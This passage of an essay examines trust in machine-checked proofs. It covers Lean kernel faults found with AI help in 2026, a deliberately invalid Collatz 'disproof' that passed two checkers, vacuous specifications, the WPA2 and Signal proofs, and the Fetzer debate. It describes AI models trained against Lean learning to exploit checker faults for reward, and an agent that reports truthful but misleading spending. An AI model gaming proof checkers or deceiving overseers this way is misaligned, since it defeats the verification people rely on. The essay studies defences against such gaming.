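Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but it lacked a different one. Jeremy Chen had already reported that unrelated fault, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof passed only the older version of nanoda, which accepted the hidden expression that Lean's kernel never inspected.

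Kumar almost certainly knew that his proof was invalid when he published it. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026) credit him with discovering the fault and Gopinathan with reporting it, and describe the proof as a demonstration that one argument can exploit unrelated faults in two checkers. Kumar also had a commercial reason to demonstrate this, because his new company uses Candle, a checker with a proof of its own correctness that he co-wrote, and the "disproof" was part of the company's launch.

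It is less clear how the proof came to fit nanoda's fault as well. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both faults were discovered at about the same time because models had recently become strong enough to find them.

### A summer of kernel faults

Until July 2026, the evidence looked good for Lean's official kernel. In March, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found seven proofs of False in Rocq and three in unofficial Lean checkers, but none in the official kernel. Nobody had reported a soundness fault in the kernel of the previous major version, Lean 3, during its release history.

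Patrick Hulin found a kernel fault with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July, three days before Kumar published. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, included both July repairs and, according to the developers, fixed three more confirmed soundness faults. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported another three, which he had found with the company's internal models. The developers fixed those in version 4.33.1 on 21 August and also included the repairs in version 4.34.0, released on 14 September. They fixed eight faults in about a month, each of which could have let Lean accept a false theorem.

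Not all of these were in the kernel's logic. One of Selsam's was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that manages the kernel's data. It mattered only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The developers also stopped using old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Some official Linux releases had used such a version. A kernel of a few thousand lines therefore depends on a good deal of code not included in that count.

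The security firm Trail of Bits found a related problem. In its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Lean 4.33.1 appears to approve an implausibly short proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function for cutting up strings of text, and the firm stresses that the kernel's logic was sound. The Lean project attributes part of the problem to a mismatch between the function's mathematical definition and the code that actually runs.

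The faults in Lean emerged in July because people, and above all AI models, looked harder, not because Lean had got worse. The clean result in March showed only that Lean had passed a test, and better models then found several faults. The September repairs don't establish that no faults remain.

The three faults Selsam reported need a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician working in good faith is very unlikely to trigger one. The danger is greater when the proof comes from an AI system that has learned to produce whatever the checker accepts. Developers increasingly use Lean to reward models during training, and a model that happens to trigger a fault would receive the same reward as one that finds a real proof.

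### Isolation, second kernels and verified checkers

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. A malicious program can interfere with the kernel because both run in the same process. For proofs from untrusted sources, the developers therefore recommend a tool called Comparator. It processes the file in a sealed-off environment, exports the finished expressions as inert data, and has a separate process check that they prove a statement the user already trusts. Comparator would have blocked an attack through the fault that Hulin found, but not the Collatz "disproof", because isolation can't correct the kernel's own errors in checking a proof.

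For that, Kang and Kim list three remedies: checking the proof again with an independent program, proving the kernel correct in a further theory, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to check. The idea behind a second checker is that, as Hindustan Times puts it, a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Lean hosts a site where anyone can submit a kernel, because disagreements between kernels expose bugs. The 2026 faults show how well this works:

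| Fault in the official kernel | Other checkers exposed to it | Other checkers not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on elaborate definitions (Collatz) | lean4lean | nanoda, which had a separate fault |
| Malformed expression not rejected | nanoda | lean4lean, as far as Lean's developers know |
| Answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | None reported | nanoda |
| Memory error in the Lean runtime | Possibly others that use the runtime | nanoda |

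Lean4lean shared the Collatz fault because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code. Nanoda is written in a different language, Rust, which protected it from the memory error, but it still accepted the malformed expression. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a sceptical paper about automated proof, attributes nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to "shared architectural blind spots". De Moura's postmortem contradicts this, since the two faults were unrelated, but the description does fit nanoda's acceptance of the malformed expression.

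Two checkers with unrelated faults can still fail together, because someone who knows a fault in each can write a single proof that triggers both, as the Collatz "disproof" did. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the invalid proofs it receives. If their failures were independent, both would accept about one in a million, but this calculation applies to proofs that are invalid by accident. A second checker still helps, because an attacker must find two faults instead of one and combine them in a single proof. How much it helps depends on how hard it is to find another fault, and AI models are making faults easier to find.

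Running an old version of a checker removes much of the benefit, because publishing a repair also reveals the fault. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof. This is why the developers urged anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

A verified checker comes with a proof that it never accepts an invalid proof. *Keel* (2026) describes one for the Linux operating system, which lets users load small programs into its core but must first check that they are safe. With Keel, Linux can accept a wider range of programs if each comes with a proof of safety. The paper proves that Keel's logic is sound, that the checker has no memory leaks, and that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of its input. The paper also reports bugs in the existing checker that Keel replaces.

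Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write Keel's proofs, but Lean, not the models, is relied on to check that they are correct. Trusting Keel therefore still means trusting another checker, since a fault in Lean could in principle have let through a false proof that Keel is sound. Relying on Lean is still worthwhile because many different proof-checking kernels can recheck this one proof, and Linux can then use Keel on any number of programs without running Lean.

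Verification also tends to be least complete where it would help most. Volunteers are verifying lean4lean in Lean itself, but elaborate inductive definitions, where the Collatz fault arose, are among the last parts remaining. Even a finished proof would show only that the checker follows Lean's rules. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean could not prove that those rules never lead to a contradiction.

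*The Industrialization of Noise* argues that trusting a Lean proof means trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system and the AI model that wrote the proof. It cites Ken Thompson, a creator of the operating system Unix, who showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler can insert hidden flaws into the programs it translates, including later versions of itself. The paper is right about the kernel, compiler and operating system, although using checkers written in different languages and built with different compilers makes a shared flaw less likely. It is wrong about the model, because the kernel checks every proof the same way, whatever its origin, so the model can do harm only by exploiting a fault elsewhere.

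### A proof that nobody has read

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, announced four months after the Collatz episode, is the hardest test of these remedies so far. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean code fills 175,187 files, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all of the proof's arguments.

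Nobody could read the proof, so people checked it by machine. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, ran several checkers on an inert export of the proof. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, are themselves verified. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people also recompiled the code without finding an error.

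Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks, which HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean passed every file, although five hit a limit on computing steps and had to be rerun with a higher one. Sutherland confirmed that the theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis as Mathlib had already defined it, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The match with Mathlib's definition rules out a proof of an easier statement under the same name, a risk the next section discusses.

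These checks address the failures known from the summer fairly well. The inert export prevents code in the files from interfering, and by November the developers had repaired the faults that Kumar, Hulin and Selsam found. A false proof would now pass only by exploiting a fault in every checker, whether the same one or different ones, including two checkers that have proofs of their own soundness. That seems unlikely, though nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

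Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge called his code "full of garbage obviously", though it compiles, and said the argument might turn out to be much simpler. He also said that his widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages was a joke. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks without finding an error and published a draft exposition, but in late November there was still no conventional proof that mathematicians could read. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a further wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

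### Whether machines can replace readers

The Clay rules reflect an older view of what makes a proof trustworthy. Its best-known defence is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the argument, retold it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere without problems. This belief doesn't come from a formal proof, they said, because almost no theorem has ever had one written out.

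De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs about programs would never earn this kind of trust, because such proofs are long and tedious, each is about one program, and nobody would read them for pleasure or build on them. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to a verifier and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "verified". They thought this message should not reassure him much.

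Defenders of machine checking reply that human readers are unreliable too. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues worry that the gap between proof in theory and in practice endangers mathematics' standing as an exact science, and they look to proof assistants to close it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further, with a workflow for designing software and hardware in which humans never review proofs and trust depends only on the kernel and the statement.

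The Collatz case partly supports both sides. Two checkers accepted a false theorem, and human suspicion exposed it within three days, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis might have predicted. But Gopinathan's report led to a repair that protects every later proof from the same fault, whereas a reader who finds a gap in one proof, as Heawood did, corrects only that proof.

The Riemann proof goes against their account more directly. The people who know Lean best declared full confidence in the proof after a day, although none of them could have read or retold it. There was still a social process, but it concerned the checkers and the statement instead of the argument. Even before these cases, Lean users used machine checking to filter proofs before giving them attention. In a December 2025 discussion, Rute (2025) pointed out that many amateur and AI-written proofs don't even compile, and that every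 extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". He added that attempts to exploit Lean's quirks had been rare until then.

Proofs about ordinary software will not attract this much scrutiny. Dozens of people recompiled the Riemann proof because it settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but few will do the same for a proof that an image decoder doesn't crash. Anthropic's 180 million lines about software libraries are also in Rocq, the system that had seven proofs of False in March. Such proofs benefit when other people scrutinize the same kernel, but their specifications do not, so the worry of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis still applies to specifications.

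In September 2026, Max, a formal-methods researcher, bet Thomas, who reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, $256 that within a year a false AI-generated Lean proof would survive expert attention for at least 48 hours. The proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time on it. Both a subtly misstated theorem and a fault in Lean would count.

Max expects models to cheat because developers train them against Lean, and such training regularly produces cheating. He says it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their Lean faults in a deliberate search or came across some while trying to earn rewards in training. Thomas agrees that models will cheat and that more faults will turn up, but he is relying on the defenders' tools. The exported file can't run any code, so experts can safely examine it in many ways, and a trick that gets past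 the kernel usually looks wrong when examined another way. For instance, Lean immediately rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz proof if someone writes it as ordinary source code.

The Collatz "disproof" is not a clear precedent in Max's favor. Three days passed before Gopinathan's report, but by Max's own account anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it cheated. Thomas worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, with too much code for anyone to audit. The Riemann proof is that large, and it has already survived far longer than 48 hours. If someone found a fatal flaw in it before the end of the year, Max would probably win.

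## Whether the specification says what was meant

Even a perfect checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean can confirm that the guard's recorded spending never exceeds 100, but the owner has to judge whether that was the right thing to prove.

### Too weak, trivially satisfied or incomplete

Suppose the programmer writes the spending requirement as "no payment exceeds 100". This is too weak, because an agent can make fifty payments of 100 units, spending 5,000 in total, and still comply.

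"Recorded spending never exceeds 100" avoids that mistake, but a useless guard can satisfy it. Suppose the programmer forgets the line that adds each payment to the total. The guard now makes every payment and records none, so recorded spending stays at 0. Lean accepts the safety proof:

```
def badStep (spent p : Nat) : Nat := spent

theorem badStep_safe (spent p : Nat) (h : spent ≤ 100) :
    badStep spent p ≤ 100 := h
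```

The proof is shorter than the one for the working guard because it assumes that the total was at most 100 before the request, which is already the conclusion. Although the proof is valid, the agent can still empty the account. Such a proof is called vacuous because its specification holds for a trivial reason and rules out nothing of interest.

To repair the specification, the programmer has to require that the record match the payments. If Pₙ is the sum of the payments the guard has actually made after n requests, the condition becomes sₙ = Pₙ and Pₙ ≤ 100. A guard that blocks every request still meets this condition, because a system that does nothing satisfies any specification that lists only what the system must never do. The owner therefore needs another clause requiring the guard to pay any request that fits within the limit.

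Contradictory assumptions also make a proof vacuous. Suppose someone confuses the sign convention and states the theorem only for requests with p < 0. Since p is never negative, no request qualifies, and the theorem holds for every guard.

Even the repaired specification is incomplete. The agent could pay the same 40-unit invoice twice and stay within the limit, because no clause mentions invoices. A careful reader can spot a weak requirement, and a program can often detect a trivially satisfied one. But neither the formula nor the proof shows that a requirement is missing, so someone has to think of the possibility of duplicate payments.

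### The vacuity test

Hardware engineers ran into vacuous proofs early because they were among the first to verify designs routinely. They used model checkers, programs that explore every reachable state of a finite design and report whether a requirement holds. For example, a requirement might say that whenever a request that fits the budget arrives, the guard eventually pays it. If a mistake in the model prevents any request from arriving, the requirement holds vacuously and the model checker reports success.

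Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997), working at IBM, published an automatic test for this in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*. It works as follows:

1. Check the requirement as written.
2. Replace one part of it with whatever makes the whole requirement hardest to satisfy. Here, "the guard eventually pays it" becomes "false", which turns the requirement into "no request that fits the budget ever arrives".
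3. Check the new requirement. If it also passes, the part that was replaced made no difference, and the original passed vacuously.

One replacement is enough because a requirement that holds with "false" in that position would hold with anything there. For a part on the "whenever" side, the hardest replacement is "true", since the requirement then has to hold in every situation. Kupferman and Vardi (1999) extended the method from a restricted class of formulas to a much more general logic in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*.

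The test is useful even when it finds no vacuity. If the altered requirement fails, the model checker produces a run that breaks it, in this case one where a suitable request arrives. The engineer can then see in that run that the guard pays the request, satisfying the original requirement for the intended reason.

Beer and colleagues reported that typically about 20% of requirements passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, meaning that the pass was no evidence that the design worked as intended. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the requirement or the description of the design's surroundings. The figure is an estimate from one company's experience with chips, so it doesn't give a rate for AI systems, but the requirements were written by professionals for commercial products.

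The test would miss the guard that records nothing. The requirement is a single comparison, and replacing that comparison with "false" makes the requirement fail immediately, so the test reports no problem. Lowering the limit from 100 to 0 would expose the fault, because a working guard would exceed the new limit with its first real payment and the broken guard never would.

### An empty record that passed every check

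Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, found nearly the same fault in specifications written by language models. They verified the dispatch loop of PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The loop turns the action a model chooses into an effect on the outside world. Like the spending guard's proof, theirs holds whatever action the AI chooses. Under the policy, an agent may read files only in its own workspace, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps.

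Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model writing the safety property so that the specification would not merely describe the code. They also applied three checks before the final verification. The specification had to be well-formed, the proof had to fail when nearly all of its main invariant was removed, and it also had to fail when a model inserted a plausible mistake.

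Moon and Varshney ran the process twice on each of two agents, once with the code hidden from the model and once with it visible. One agent handled data that had no matching field in their prepared template. When the code was hidden, the model used an existing field as a stand-in, and the resulting property had some content. When the code was visible, the model identified the mismatch and left the field empty. One safety clause then stated, in effect, that every entry in an empty record was acceptable. Dafny accepted the proof and all three checks passed, although nothing was monitoring that part of the agent's behaviour.

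Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their checks are necessary but not sufficient. The checks examine the main invariant but not each safety clause. Applying the IBM test to the clause itself should have caught the fault, because replacing "is acceptable" with "false" gives "the record is always empty", which was also true. Moon and Varshney propose a check that would also catch it, by confirming that the record behind each safety clause can contain something. Four runs are too few to establish how often models leave such gaps, but in these runs the model with more information wrote the more vacuous specification.

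### The WPA2 handshake

A specification can pass every vacuity test and still leave out the property that matters. In 2017, most protected Wi-Fi networks used the WPA2 standard. When a device joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and authenticates the two parties.

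In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) showed how to decrypt traffic without breaking either property. The device installs the key when it receives the third message and confirms with the fourth. If an attacker blocks the fourth message, the access point sends the third again, and many devices then install the same key a second time. This resets the counter meant to make each packet's encryption different.

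WPA2 encrypts a message m by combining it with a stream of bits k, computed from the key and the counter. The encrypted message is c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the counter repeats, two messages use the same k, which cancels out when the encrypted messages are combined, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂. An attacker who can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a standard network message, can then compute m₂.

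The attacker never learns the key and never impersonates anyone, so the 2005 theorem remains true. The theorem didn't state that a device installs each key only once, and the model of the handshake didn't include installation, so the gap was in both the specification and the system model. Users wanted their traffic to stay private, which the proof didn't establish. Manufacturers fixed the problem by preventing reinstallation. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) then proved the repaired protocol secure in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, using a model that includes the counters and the encryption of data.

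### The proof of Signal's library

Google DeepMind tried to close this kind of gap with its Signal proof, published on 10 November 2026, by proving protocol-level security properties of the compiled code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes theorems about libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. The theorems cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps changing the keys afterwards.

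The proved properties include authentication and the secrecy of the handshake. Forward secrecy means someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means a conversation can become private again after a temporary break-in. Libnanews' *Signal* points out that this recovery doesn't help against an intruder who keeps access to the phone's secrets.

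The proofs use two standard descriptions of an attacker. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption can't be broken without the right key, and that the attacker can only intercept, combine and resend messages. In a computational proof, the attacker is any sufficiently fast algorithm, and the theorem bounds its chance of success. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, while a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum computer. Libnanews adds that the handshake's authentication still depends on an assumption about classical cryptography, so "post-quantum" describes only part of its security.

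The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean in a four-week project. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides this into 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million that connect it to individual machine instructions. All of it depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which Lean can't check against anyone's intentions. That is 0.4% of the length of the proof, but it would fill 520 pages at 50 lines per page.

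Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that most of their effort went into specifications, because "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". An exact specification of forward secrecy, for example, must state which keys a thief obtains and when, and whether he can also alter messages in transit. If it assumes too weak a thief, the theorem is easier to prove but protects users from less. Lean would accept a proof of either version, and the agents would probably finish the weaker one sooner. ETV Bharat reports that human experts reviewed every specification.

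The team also tested whether the specifications exclude real mistakes. They put two previously repaired bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each version violated a symbolic security theorem. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the buggy versions safe, which might only mean that the agents gave up. But the team already knew about both bugs, and the same test can't be run on a type of mistake that nobody has thought of.

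EconoTimes reports that the team verified only a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, for conversations between two people. They excluded key generation and assumed that the basic cryptographic operations work as described. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read its messages and every theorem could still be true. Tom's Hardware notes that the proof probably wouldn't catch malicious code added to the app to copy messages, although the same article summarises the result as "Signal is safe". ETV Bharat's headline extends the result to WhatsApp, which uses the protocol but which the team didn't verify. The researchers are more careful, writing in a passage quoted by ETV Bharat that the code "delivers the security protections our experts specified".

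### When a language model writes the definitions

Succinct, a cryptography company, had less success when it let a model draft the specification. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes formalising about 30 pages of new arguments for VEIL, a tool that adds privacy to a type of cryptographic proof. Two versions of Claude Opus wrote the definitions, theorem statements and proofs, and people reviewed the definitions and statements over dozens of rounds.

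The proofs needed little human attention, but the definitions contained errors that were easy to miss. Claude repeatedly confused the order of "for every" and "there exists", which is the difference between "every lock has a key that opens it" and "there is a key that opens every lock". The second statement is much stronger. Claude has to prove more than necessary if it replaces a theorem's intended conclusion, while a theorem that has it as an assumption in place of the intended one applies to fewer cases and may be much less useful.

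Claude also defined the dishonest participants too weakly. At each round of the protocol, they lacked some information that a real attacker would have collected by then. A theorem that no such participant can cheat does not rule out cheating by a better-informed one.

At least one mistake in the definitions weakened a theorem. According to Dalal, Claude still proved the stronger version from the paper, although the weaker one would have been easier. He says the team never caught Claude taking shortcuts, but this is one project, reported by the company that ran it. Lean would also have accepted the weaker theorem. The formalisation also revealed an error in the paper, which had claimed perfect privacy for a protocol that achieves only statistical privacy, a slightly weaker form.

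The whole exercise took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas Dalal considers ten times common. He nevertheless advises writing the definitions by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model. The team found most of the errors only after building a page that shows the Lean code next to the English statements, which suggests that reading the code alone is a poor way to find them.

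### How to test a specification

A specification is a mathematical object, so people can experiment with it before anyone proves that a program meets it. One method is to derive facts that ought to follow from it. The account's owner expects that at most 100 units will ever leave through the guard. Someone who tries to derive this from "recorded spending never exceeds 100" will fail, and the failed attempt shows that the specification doesn't link records to payments. Another method, for a theorem with assumptions, is to find one case that satisfies them all. Trying this would have exposed the requirement that p be below zero.

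Testers can also check that a specification rejects bad programs, as DeepMind did with the old Signal bugs. If there are no historical bugs to use, they can make small changes to a correct program, such as deleting the line that records a payment, and see whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification does not rule out the change.

Two people can also formalise the same requirement independently and try to prove their versions equivalent. One might use the guard's running total and the other the bank's list of payments. The proof would fail for the guard that records nothing. This check works less well when both people start from the same incomplete description, since neither is likely to think of duplicate invoices. A definition that predates the project is a better comparison. The Riemann proof had this advantage because its theorem matched a definition already in Lean's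 mathematical library.

Some specifications can also run as programs, so testers can give them concrete cases and compare the results with what people expect or what existing software does. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recommend using formal models this way even before a full proof exists. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the argument, but their example is useful. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked an AI model to formalise a software kit for building agents and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but add that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because that depends on whether the formal model and the specification are right.

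Each of these methods compares the specification with something else a person believes to be right, such as an expected consequence or the answer to an example. Someone could prove that the specification meets a more abstract one, but would then have to judge the more abstract one. Recent papers acknowledge this. In *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026), an AI system finds and formalises theorems, which Lean and an independent verifier then check, but a theorem counts as verified only once the human authors confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. *Praxis* (2026), a cryptography paper, says that the faithfulness of its definitions is "checked by reading, as for every formalization".

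*Praxis* also lists where its Lean version departs from the written argument. The Lean proof counts how many times an attacker consults certain idealised components but not the computation in between, so it can't express the attacker's running time. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof, with no axioms beyond the three standard ones, wouldn't know that running time was left out.

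The other methods are useful despite the need for human judgement, because they can turn a hard question into easier ones. An owner who can't read a formula with three nested quantifiers can still say whether the guard should pay the same invoice twice.

### Why harm is harder to specify than memory safety

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory it has permission to use. The system model already contains everything this definition refers to, including addresses, instructions and permissions. The same definition works for an image decoder and a web browser, whatever their users want from them. If a program violates it, anyone can replay the run and see the violation.

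Harm has none of these advantages. Suppose we define harm as leaving the owner worse off than before. An agent that buys sensible insurance then counts as harmful whenever the owner makes no claim, while one that sabotages a profitable sale does not, because the owner has no less money than before. We could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, but the specification would then need a model of events that never took place and a rule for choosing among them. It would also need to weigh the owner's interests against other people's. Replaying the run wouldn't settle a disagreement about any of this.

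Deception is difficult to specify for a different reason. A rule against false statements forbids honest mistakes and fiction, but it permits an agent that has spent 500 units on a second card to report, truthfully, "I have spent 80 units through the guard". To exclude that report, the specification has to refer to what the owner will conclude from it and perhaps to what the agent is trying to achieve. A description of the program's instructions contains neither, and aims, like beliefs, are difficult to read out of a neural network.

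Moon and Varshney restrict actions instead of defining harm. They argue that many of the worst failures, including stealing a model's weights, making irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring, require an agent to act through some interface, where a verified program can block the action. This is a good reason to specify actions first, but the guarantee weakens as the interface allows more, and it rules out very little if the agent may run arbitrary commands. Moon and Varshney also place truthfulness and non-deception outside their method's scope. A verified guard can limit an agent to emailing people on an approved list, but it can't stop the agent from lying to them.

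Gaps in a specification matter more when an AI system writes the program as well as the proof, because any program that meets the specification counts as a solution. The easiest way to guarantee memory safety is to write a program that does nothing, which its users would notice at once. But if the specification relies on an approximate definition of harm or deception, the easiest way to meet it might be to build a system that seems helpful and exploits whatever the definition leaves out.

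## Whether the program behaves as its model does

A system can still fail when its specification is right and its proof is valid, because the machine does something its mathematical description leaves out. The guard's system model, for instance, adds whole numbers of any size, which no computer can do.

### A guard that runs out of numbers

Suppose the guard runs on a small payment chip that stores each number in 8 bits, which can represent the numbers from 0 to 255. When a sum is larger, the chip keeps only the remainder after division by 256, so 255 + 1 gives 0. The agent has spent 90 units and requests a payment of 200. The true sum is 290, but the chip computes 290 − 256 = 34. Since 34 is below 100, the guard makes the payment and records a total of 34.

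The account has now lost 290 units, and the agent can keep spending. A request for 250 brings the record to 284 − 256 = 28, so the guard allows that too. Recorded spending never exceeds 100 on this chip, so an auditor who checks only the record sees nothing wrong.

The Lean proof remains valid because it is about `Nat`, Lean's type of whole numbers, which has no upper limit. A better specification would not have helped without a change to the model. With `Nat`, one can also prove that the record always equals the sum of the payments, the condition that repaired the specification in the previous section, but the chip violates that condition with the payment of 200.

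The remedy is for the model to compute the new total after an allowed payment as the remainder of sₙ + p after division by 256. The proof that the record matches the payments then fails, and tracing the failure leads to cases like a total of 90 and a payment of 200. The programmer can then rewrite the guard's check as p ≤ 100 − *spent*. The subtraction never goes below zero, because *spent* is at most 100, and any payment that passes keeps the sum at or below 100, so the sum never wraps round.

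Computer scientists have known about this problem since the beginnings of program verification. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, listed nine laws of arithmetic, such as x + y = y + x, that hold both for the unlimited whole numbers and for the finite set a computer can store. He then described three ways a machine might handle a sum that is too large, each with its own axiom about the largest number, *max*:

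| What the machine does | Axiom | What the original guard does with 90 + 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Never completes the operation | max + 1 does not exist | Stops before paying |
| Returns the largest number | max + 1 = max | Computes 255 and blocks the payment |
| Wraps round | max + 1 = 0 | Computes 34 and pays |

A proof that uses one of these axioms applies only to machines that satisfy it, so Hoare wanted programmers to state the axiom as a condition of the result. The guard's proof assumes unlimited numbers but doesn't mention the chip, so someone has to notice that the chip doesn't satisfy that assumption.

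### Fetzer's argument and the replies

Hoare's paper opens with the claim that programming is an exact science, because one can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. In September 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer attacked this idea in *Program verification*. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A proof can give certainty about abstract objects, whose properties follow from their definitions.
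2. An algorithm is an abstract object. A program in a computer's memory is part of a physical system and causes things to happen.
3. We learn how physical systems behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Fetzer concluded that using verification to guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability was "not even a theoretical possibility". The overflowing guard illustrates his point, since nobody can deduce from a theorem about whole numbers how many bits a particular chip has.

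Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he had attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field claimed that proofs give an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that he was attacking Hoare's account, and that his target was a straw man only if Hoare's position was one.

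Both sides can cite Hoare's text. Its first sentence sounds much like the view Fetzer attacked. But near the end, Hoare writes that once someone has proved the program, its compiler and the hardware design correct, confidence in the results is limited only by "the reliability of the electronics". He had therefore already conceded that a physical part can fail even if its design has been proved correct.

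The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute for mathematicians and described one of the better replies, which came from Bevier, Smith and Young. They argued that a proof can extend down to the logic gates in a processor. A physical gate doesn't always behave like the corresponding logical function, but it nearly always does, and someone who denies any useful connection between the two would have to reject physics as well. This answers part of the problem well. A proof that reached the chip's gates would have exposed the guard's overflow, because the circuit that does the addition has only eight output bits, though the proof would still have relied on the gates working.

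Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thought that both camps tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it describes. In his view, a correctness proof shows that the program will behave as proved if the model fits the machine. Mathematics usually cannot establish that a model fits, whether it describes a computer or anything else. Engineers use the same reasoning when they calculate areas or orbits, and they trust it because the models have worked before. Barwise considered models of computers better than most, since people design computers and understand fairly well how they work.

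John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took a similar view. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), a draft reply to Fetzer, lists ways a verified program could still go wrong. The machine might break, its manual might describe it incorrectly, or the compiler might contain a mistake. McCarthy added that we would be much better off if broken machines were the usual cause of software failures.

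By early 1990 the disagreement had narrowed considerably. In a post to an internet discussion group, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), Fetzer restated his position as the claim that proofs give inconclusive evidence about a program's performance and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing against him, replied that he disagreed with effectively none of it. Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois objected that testing gives no absolute guarantee either, so it was misleading to single out proofs as inconclusive.

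Fetzer was right that the step from model to machine is never purely deductive. But this is hardly an objection to verification, as his critics argued, because the same is true of every engineering calculation. The practical question is how often the models are wrong, and neither side had much evidence about that.

The same discussion includes an example very close to the spending guard. Several patients had died after treatment with a radiation machine, the Therac-25, and Johnson believed it had emitted too much power. He suggested putting a limit in the one subroutine that turns on the power. This would show that the program never requests a fatal amount. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, corrected him. The machine had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. Even a perfect proof of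 Johnson's subroutine would not have prevented this, because his description of the danger included the power but not the filter.

### What testers find in verified software

If mismatches between models and machines are common, testers should be able to find faults in verified software, mostly in places that the proofs don't cover. A test in April 2026 found this pattern in lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte returns the original data.

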